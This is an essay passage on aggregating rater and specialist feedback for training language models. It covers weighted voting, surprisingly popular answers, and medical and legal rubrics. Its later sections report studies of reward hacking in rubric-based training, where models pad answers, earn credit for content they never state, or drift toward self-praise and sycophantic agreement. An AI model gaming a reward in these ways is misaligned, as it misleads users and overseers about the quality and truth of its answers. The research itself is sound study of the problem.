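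To measure accuracy, a developer needs test questions with known answers about the same kind of claim. A short test can mislead, because a rater who is right 40% of the time will still get more than half of 25 questions right about 15% of the time. With very few questions the formula fails, since a rater who answers three out of three questions correctly gets an infinite weight.

Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight for short tests, p − ½, where p is the rater's score on the test. It gives an outstanding specialist much less influence than log-odds weights do. A specialist who is right 99% of the time can outvote 11 lay raters who are each right 60% of the time under log-odds weights, but only four under the cautious weights.

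Raters sometimes choose among more than two answers. For K answers, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which combines the answers of several language models, uses the weight ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of being right. With four answers, a rater who is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight of 0.69, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time. This weight makes sense if mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. A misconception concentrates mistakes on one wrong answer, and *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that agreement can be both high and wrong only when mistakes are concentrated in this way.

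### Inferring skill from agreement

Tests with known answers cost money, and in 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates raters' accuracy without them. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips, describes four steps:

1. Estimate the correct answer to each question from the raters' labels.
2. Treat these estimates as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
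4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

The second step calculates separate error rates for each possible correct answer. The method can therefore distinguish a rater who approves nearly everything from one who rejects nearly everything, even if both are equally accurate overall.

Giving specialist raters more weight can work very well. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters, two of them adversarial, who missed true matches more often than they accepted false ones. With three votes per item, Dawid–Skene, which weights votes by each rater's estimated error rates, recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote.

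But the method assumes that, among claims with the same correct answer, one rater's label doesn't help predict another's, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Raters who share a misconception violate this assumption. Suppose five lay raters and one specialist judge 100 claims. The specialist is right about all of them, while the lay raters are all right about the same 80 and share a misconception about each of the other 20.

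In the first step, the lay answer always wins because it has at least five of the six votes. In the second, the lay raters therefore appear to have made no errors and the specialist 20, so the method estimates that the lay raters are 100% accurate and the specialist 80%, the reverse of their true accuracies. The third step then confirms the lay raters' misconceptions.

Replacing lay raters with several model judges does not remove the problem, because models can make the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and found that up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges of answers. Each was 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges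 would have.

Collecting more votes will not help either. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) considers AI agents that select items for a human assessor and may all see those items in the same way. The paper proves that no statistic calculated from the agents' outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. The proof does not depend on the agents being machines, so it should also apply to people who share a misconception.

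An outside check on a random sample does help. In Chang and Zhang's example, AI reviewers pass over 800 of 1,000 papers. If human experts read a random 192 of the 800, they can estimate how many good papers the reviewers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. The sample does not have to grow with the number of reviewers. A developer could likewise have specialists check a random sample of lay labels, however many lay raters there are.

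### Asking raters to predict one another

Chang and Zhang's theorem covers methods that use only the answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also ask each person to predict how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people gave than the group predicted.

Suppose raters are asked whether people have to wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, and 65% say yes. Those who say yes have no reason to expect much disagreement, and predict on average that 90% of raters will say yes. The 35% who say no know that the misconception is common, and predict on average that 75% will say yes. The average prediction across all raters is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 75% ≈ 85%. Only 65% say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins despite having a minority of the votes.

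Prelec and colleagues justify the method by imagining two possible worlds. In the actual world, the common belief is false and 60% of people hold it. In the other world, it is true and 90% hold it. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of how many people hold the belief fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share, 60%, is lower than they predicted, which reveals that the belief is false.

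The method therefore needs some raters who know the truth and realise that many others do not. If the informed 35% had assumed that the rule was common knowledge and predicted only 30% for "yes", and the others had predicted 70%, the average prediction would have been 56%. "Yes", with 65% of the votes, would then have been surprisingly popular, and the method would have selected the misconception.

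Across 490 questions, Prelec and colleagues' method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It also agreed with the truth better than a majority vote did when professional dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant. It reduced errors by 48% on questions about US state capitals, but by only 14% on general knowledge questions, the only ones put to Mechanical Turk workers. For 81% of the general knowledge questions, the predicted split was between 40% and 60%. When people predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

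If a developer collects rankings, the original method would require raters to predict how often others would choose each possible ranking, and nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) offers a version that needs only partial votes and predictions. Raters would also have to say which answer is correct rather than which they prefer, because an answer can be surprisingly popular for its tone, which doesn't make it more accurate.

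### Learning reliability during training

Developers can also estimate raters' reliability while they train the model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, calculate the probability that each recorded choice is correct:

c = m·η / (m·η + (1 − m)(1 − η))

Here η is the rater's estimated reliability, and m is the probability, according to the model in training, that the choice is correct. The choice counts with weight c and the opposite choice with weight 1 − c. The rater's new reliability is the average of c over all their choices.

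The method raised models' win rates by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a general test in which a model judge compares answers. The researchers also report clear improvements with MultiPref, a dataset of real judgements by multiple raters. These gains are useful, but they do not show whether the models became more accurate about medicine or law.

A misconception could distort this method's results much as it distorts Dawid–Skene's. Suppose that lay raters' choices have trained the model to favour a false answer, so m is only 5% when a specialist chooses the true one. Even if the specialist's estimated reliability is 90%, c is about 32%. The method therefore treats the specialist's choice as probably wrong and gives the false answer about two-thirds of the weight in that comparison. The low c also lowers the specialist's reliability score. Cao and colleagues prove that their method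 can recover raters' true reliability, but the proof assumes a model whose preferences already match the true ones.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first apply Dawid–Skene, then give more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. They measure agreement as 1 minus the entropy of the weighted vote. For equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote scores 1 and a 3–2 vote about 0.03. A further formula gives even the most divided comparison at least half the maximum weight.

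Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training. But when every rater shares a misconception, the vote is unanimous and the comparison gets the greatest possible weight. If one specialist objects, the comparison counts for less, but the majority's answer usually still wins. The method also needs several raters per comparison, and three would cost roughly three times as much as one.

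### Choosing whom to ask

Instead of correcting lay votes afterwards, a developer can ask a specialist in the first place. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that the reliability of a judgement depends on both the person and the question. A pharmacist may be an excellent judge of drug interactions and a poor judge of tenancy law. They represent this by adding a reliability parameter, β, to the usual model of preferences:

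P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · (r_A − r_B))

This β varies with the rater and the question, and the developer does not know its value in advance. It is unrelated to the penalty in preference optimisation, which is also written β. If A is better by 1 point, a rater with β = 0 chooses it 50% of the time and a rater with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time.

The researchers trained programs to control two simulated machines, using feedback from four artificial teachers with different specialities. The average score for making a figure walk rose from 259 when a randomly chosen teacher judged each comparison to 890 when the most expert teacher did. For balancing a pole on a cart, it rose from 396 to 756, though the scores varied widely over just five runs. The researchers told the program which teacher was most expert, which nobody could do reliably with real people.

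No single teacher's speciality covered some of the comparisons, so nobody could judge them well. A question about detaining a psychiatric patient could cause the same problem, because a psychiatrist may not know the law and a lawyer may not know the illness.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) also account for the cost of each teacher's time. At each step, their program decides whether to ask for advice and which teacher to ask. In 20 simulated tasks that involved recommending research papers, it did better when it could choose the teacher than when it was assigned one at random.

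The most reliable teacher was not always the most informative. A perfect teacher always chooses the better option, whether it is slightly or vastly better. A less reliable teacher makes more mistakes when the options are close, so the frequency of those mistakes shows how large the difference is. This is a reason to keep some lay raters, but only for questions on which their mistakes are random. In both studies β is never negative, so a teacher can be ignorant but not systematically wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, defines β as any real number, which allows for raters with misconceptions.

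Freedman and colleagues also simulated a vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of varying price and accuracy. A strategy that never paid for a test earned a slightly higher average reward than their program, but it failed to identify the best vaccine. A developer who judges specialists by short-term savings could make a similar mistake.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes selecting prompts and raters together, and proves that this gives better reward estimates than selecting only one of the two or choosing at random.

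Sending only some prompts to specialists could save a lot of money. Suppose a comparison costs $1 per prompt from a lay rater and $20 from a specialist, and that 500 of 10,000 prompts need a specialist. Using specialists for every prompt would cost $200,000. Using them for only those 500, and lay raters for the rest, would cost $19,500, about twice the $10,000 that lay raters alone would cost.

The saving depends on finding the 500 that need a specialist. The question in *Cancer-Myth* about an uncle's colostomy bag, for example, looks like a request for social advice. A program that sorts prompts by topic might send it to a lay rater, who may not notice the false premise. Sorting by the claims in the answers would catch more of these cases, but the program would need some medical knowledge.

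### Who decides what counts as accurate

The main objection to weighting is that it can hide value choices by treating them as differences in skill. For example, a developer might test raters against a psychiatrist's answers, including one on whether a chatbot should help a patient who has decided to stop an antidepressant against medical advice. Raters who share the psychiatrist's view of patients' autonomy will seem more accurate and gain influence over other questions too. Someone who later looks at the weights will see that these raters were judged "reliable", but not that their values contributed to that judgment.

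The mathematics doesn't support this use of weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect. Coyne accepts reasoning like Condorcet's for objective facts, but not for community standards, where the range of opinion is what the developer wants to measure. The same problem arises with specialists, because psychiatrists can disagree on principle, and it is then unclear what 90% accuracy would mean.

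In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what is lost when only one answer to a prompt is chosen as the winner. Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts, mostly about situations in which people's values might differ. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants judged whether each answer was acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, most of those three participants accepted at least two answers, so choosing one winner would have discarded an answer that most of them accepted.

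The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem. Participants accepted about 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would have given roughly 80% of prompts two or more answers with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some discarded answers reflected coherent local or practical concerns. Regardless of why participants accepted several answers, a weighted vote that picks one winner would also discard acceptable ones.

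The reply is to weight raters by accuracy only on questions of fact. Coyne recommends dividing raters' work into separate dimensions and treating each according to the role raters play in it. In the antidepressant example, specialists would get more weight only on the facts about withdrawal. A representative group would decide whether the chatbot should help, either with equal votes or with a method that keeps their disagreement in the data.

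This answers much of the objection, although the line between fact and value is sometimes hard to draw. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A heavily weighted historian could turn one reasonable reading into the only correct answer. The developer also has to decide how much a factual error should count against an otherwise kind and clear answer, and can't settle that by measuring raters' accuracy.

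## Scoring answers against criteria written by specialists

A specialist can write a rubric of what a good answer must contain before any answers exist, rather than choose between finished answers. Take the question about an uncle with colorectal cancer who expects to wear a colostomy bag forever. An oncologist could write that the answer should mention that surgeons can often reconnect the bowel, and say how many points this is worth. A model judge then checks an answer against each item in the rubric.

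The judge only has to check whether the answer contains the claim about the bag that the oncologist wrote down, and no longer has to know which claim is true. The oncologist's criteria can also be reused to score any number of answers, including the thousands a model writes during training.

### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics come from OpenAI. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations between a model and a patient or clinician, and 48,562 criteria for scoring the model's answers. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) explains, and the negative ones describe things an answer should not contain. The score is:

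score = points of all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose the oncologist gives 10 points for mentioning that surgeons can often reconnect the bowel, 5 for advice on social situations, and −8 for stating that the bag is always permanent. A lay rater might like an answer that offers the social advice and repeats the myth, but it would score (5 − 8)/15 = −0.2.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model's verdicts agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians' verdicts agreed with one another. The usual measure of this agreement is macro F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye,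 Yue and colleagues, 2025). *MeditronFO* (2026) gives 0.672 for physicians and 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a newer open model.

Matching the physicians is not a very demanding standard, since they often disagreed with each other. The comparison also covers only 34 general criteria that many conversations share, such as one on referring emergencies. Most criteria are much more specific. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) had been written for a single conversation. A criterion about colostomy bags would be one of these, so the published agreement figures do not cover the criteria most likely to mention a misconception. A concrete fact may be easier to check than a general quality, but a judge's record on one type of criterion is a poor guide to its record on the other. For example, Gemma-4-31B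 was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria and stricter on the general ones.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, appeared in 2026. A large panel of clinicians again wrote positive and negative criteria for each question (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026, *When Rubrics Fail*).

### Rubrics written by lawyers

The closest legal counterpart in English is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a company that sells training data. People with law degrees wrote its 500 legal tasks and 9,092 criteria. Nearly half of the tasks are questions from users without legal expertise. For each criterion, the writers chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number of points within that level. Independent experts who checked the legal and financial rubrics accepted 93.9% of the criteria. On a sample of 101 tasks, GPT-4.1's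 verdicts agreed with the experts' (Cohen's kappa 0.605) about as well as the experts' verdicts agreed with one another (0.589).

For a question about dismissal in Missouri, a lawyer could write the state's rule into the criteria. A judge model that had learned other countries' employment law would then be less likely to apply it by mistake. PRBench encouraged its writers to hint at the location in the question itself, so that the model being tested could also identify which law applied.

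*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to Chinese law, with 649 questions and 12,337 criteria. About three-quarters of the questions came from real requests for legal advice. One question is who gets paid first from the sale of a car when a mechanic, a lender with a registered mortgage and a second lender holding the car all have claims on it. An answer loses points if it puts the mechanic behind the lenders.

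Because each criterion belongs to a category, the scores show weaknesses that an overall preference would hide. Kimi K2.6, the model with the highest total, earned 93% of the available points for clarity and structure but only 69% for legal accuracy.

The rubrics cost about $154,000 for 872 questions, or $177 per question, with three legal experts working on each. The researchers later dropped some of these questions. The judge disagreed with the experts on about one item in five, which suggests it made a fair number of mistakes.

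### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training. For each question, the model being trained wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the criteria, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. The researchers tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. With explicit scoring, the judge decides whether each item is met, and a fixed formula adds up the weights:

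r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of item j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if not. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The pitfalls are worded positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose a user's brother has not come home, and the rubric has one item of each kind. The essential item is to advise contacting the police, and the important one is to list the details officers will need. The optional item is to suggest calling friends and hospitals. The pitfall is telling the user to wait 24 hours before reporting him missing.

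| Answer | Weight earned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four items | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| Leaves out the details for the police | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Complete, but says to wait 24 hours | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Says to call the police now, and nothing else | 1.9 | 0.66 |

The complete answer with the dangerous myth scores higher than the short answer without it, so training would favour the myth if these were the only two answers. Subtracting 0.9 for the myth, following HealthBench's method, would change the scores but not their order. To reverse the order, the developer would have to give the pitfall a weight above 1.0, the combined weight of the important and optional items. Training can therefore reward a misconception that a specialist has correctly identified, because someone else chose the weights.

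With implicit scoring, the judge reads the whole list of criteria, including labels such as "essential" and "important", and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The judge may treat the 24-hour myth as disqualifying or as a minor flaw, and the mark doesn't show which. This method still gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, the model trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's marks without a rubric.

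### Who writes the criteria

In the main experiments of *Rubrics as Rewards*, models rather than specialists wrote the criteria for all of the roughly 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from reference answers. Farrow and colleagues list several other large collections of rubrics that models wrote. Specialists may have influenced some of these rubrics through the reference answers, but they did not write all of those answers.

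Gunjal and colleagues also compared criteria written by physicians with criteria written by models for the same 3,500 HealthBench conversations. They trained a small model on each set of criteria and tested it on 1,000 other conversations.

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
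| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' criteria did no better than the model's when the model had a good answer to work from, even though physicians also wrote the criteria for the test, which should have given theirs an advantage. Specialist knowledge seems to matter more than who turns it into criteria. But the score covers everything from tone to completeness, so a difference in how often the models repeated myths could easily go unnoticed.

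Ye, Yue and colleagues found more reason to prefer criteria written by physicians. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and had it grade its own answers against the physicians' criteria. Its score on the hardest HealthBench questions rose from 0.147 to 0.500, above GPT-5's 0.462. Training on 4,000 artificial conversations and their criteria helped less, but the questions also differed, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap.

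*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examines what each kind of writer leaves out of their criteria, which can't be seen from a score. Five dietitians, five lay people who had received nutrition advice, and five models wrote criteria for the same three requests. The researchers repeated the study with maths teachers and former pupils. Everyone wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised them after seeing three models' answers.

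In nutrition, the dietitians wrote criteria that required expertise. One wanted answers to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and another wrote that advice on losing weight should not include ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting. The lay people cared more about clear language, layout and cost, and wrote no criteria about the safety of a diet. The models' criteria mostly restated the request. One required a warning against harmful or unsustainable diets but didn't name any, so the judge has to decide which diets are harmful.

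Seeing the answers helped the dietitians notice further dangers. After one answer recommended paleo diets and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion excluding them. The models tended to write criteria for whatever the answers already contained, so an answer's mistakes could become the standard for judging it.

The study is small, and the researchers did not check whether the criteria were true. Lay people left out the safety of diets, but that doesn't show they would have written myths into a rubric, and specialists can write them in too. One dietitian wrote that a person with Crohn's disease should be told to drink half their body weight in pounds as ounces of fluid, or about three litres a day for someone weighing 200 pounds. This is a popular rule of thumb, not an established requirement. Other dietitians could have outweighed this one in a vote, but if the rule were in a rubric,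 every answer that left it out would lose points, however good the reason.

A second specialist could catch such items, which is why several experts worked on each rubric in PRBench and LexRubric. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence, and proposes deriving each item from published guidelines. This would help more with settled facts than with questions on which psychiatrists of different schools disagree.

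### Reward hacking

Training rewards a model for convincing the judge that it has met the criteria, whether or not it has. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the answers don't improve. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) measured it by training copies of a small Qwen model with two judges, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies checked the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit.

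With the weak judge, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited medical items early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred a claim the answer never made, or gave credit just for being on the right topic.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. On the medical questions, when the three leading models used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

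Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics, which were written by models, are partly to blame. About 90% of the weight was for including something and less than 9% for avoiding something or being correct, so a model could earn points by adding material. Its answers grew longer, and the number of false claims rose with the number of claims. In HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the share for avoiding errors and unwanted content was higher, at 22.5%, but still much smaller than the share for including things. The researchers did not test whether changing the weights would fix the problem. The checkers were also models, so they may have shared some of the judges' errors.

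When a judge has many unknown preferences, it is hard to identify what a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced one preference at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and added 0.5 to an answer's reward if it had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The bonus was large, since they counted a score above 0.5 without the bonus as success.

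| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubric, no planted preference | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases that bless the user | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Training with the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than it was at the start. Every run used the same physicians' criteria, so good criteria did not protect against a judge with a strong preference. Real judges' preferences are probably weaker. But GPT-4's comparisons of answers matched those of lay users more closely than those of dietitians. If a judge shares a lay preference for detail or reassurance, that preference could act as a small bonus and influence the model even though specialists wrote every criterion.

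### Credit for content that is not there

A judge can also give points for something the answer leaves out. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where he lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it the points for asking.

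To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general remarks and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit much less than it should have.

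This could make a criterion ineffective against the misconception it targets. If the criterion requires an answer to tell the uncle that surgeons can often reconnect the bowel, the judge might still give the points to an answer saying that treatment varies and his surgeon can explain the options. That answer would leave him believing that the bag is permanent, and training would then not favor an answer that corrects him.

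The remedy in *MetaRubric* is to have the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

A vague answer that gets 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage now earns nothing. The method also revises unclear criteria during training and trains the model on pairs of questions that differ in one important fact. Compared with training on a fixed judge, it raised scores by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test about medical research, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on the hardest HealthBench questions. The method introduced these changes together, so the gains can't be credited to the three scores alone. *PLawBench* (2026), another Chinese legal benchmark, uses a simpler precaution,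 with instructions for the judge to credit only what is explicit in the answer.

### Misconceptions that no criterion mentions

Even a perfect judge can't deduct points for an error that the rubric doesn't cover. Farrow and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's o3 answer medical questions. Another model, which did not see the rubric, then added one error to each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed danger. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs of answers. In 80% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

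The errors often left the score unchanged on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical test. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored almost the same as the safe original. The rubrics detected errors best when a criterion stated the fact in question, and worst when the errors were additional or unexpected.

In a separate experiment on pairs of correct and false answers, the correct answer scored higher under a detailed rubric in about 77% of the hardest pairs. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, this fell to about 47%, and 39% of the pairs were tied. The remaining criteria mostly covered qualities such as relevance and completeness, which a well-written false answer can also have.

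Popular misconceptions should be easier to cover than random errors, because a specialist can anticipate them, using public surveys if necessary. For each question, a developer could ask the specialist which myths might appear in answers, then write a criterion against each. Farrow and colleagues found that criteria aimed at known types of error improved detection, as did looking claims up in outside sources. Both methods also flagged problems in some of the original answers, so they would sometimes penalise a model for an answer without the planted error.

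One result from *Rubrics as Rewards* seems to count against this proposal. Removing all the pitfall items left the trained model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. But a model had written those pitfalls, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it could not predict the mistakes that matter. In their published example, about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, the pitfall is an omission rather than a false belief: the answer fails to mention the risk of correcting the problem too quickly. Nobody in these studies trained a model on pitfalls written by specialists who knew which myths patients believe.

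### Values in the criteria

Criteria about a model's manner can affect how it handles facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking instructions for a judge that stressed a value such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. They paired each set with one that stressed the opposite. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts.

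The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model on the same prompts with each set of instructions, then counted how often the copies agreed with users who should have been corrected. On average, the models trained to show the values did so 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for their opposites and 37.89% for a model trained with neutral instructions. The difference between the models trained to show the values and their opposites was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points. The average difference grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000.

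These effects are modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce them. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. Still, this experiment comes closer than most to isolating the effect of criteria on an attitude, since only the judge's instructions changed. A specialist could cause the same problem unintentionally. A psychologist who wants answers to validate the client's feelings might ask only that they "validate the client", and the judge might also reward agreement with the client's belief that antidepressants are addictive.

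### Written principles

A developer can also write principles that apply to all questions, rather than criteria for each one, in a document often called a constitution or model specification. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 that used a fixed set of principles. Both approaches move influence from the raters to the people who write the criteria or principles. If the developer publishes the text, outsiders can at least read it and object.

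Principles are less useful against factual errors. An instruction to be accurate about medicine contains no medical facts, so a judge has to rely on what it learned in training, including any misconceptions. Farrow and colleagues found that judges varied considerably in how well they told correct answers from false ones when they used one general rubric for all questions, and varied less when each question had its own detailed rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* also found that criteria written for each question worked better for training than a fixed list of general criteria.

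Principles are better suited to questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should help someone stop an antidepressant against medical advice. The company can decide such a question once and apply the answer everywhere, though the people who write its principles may have no better claim than the raters to speak for the public.
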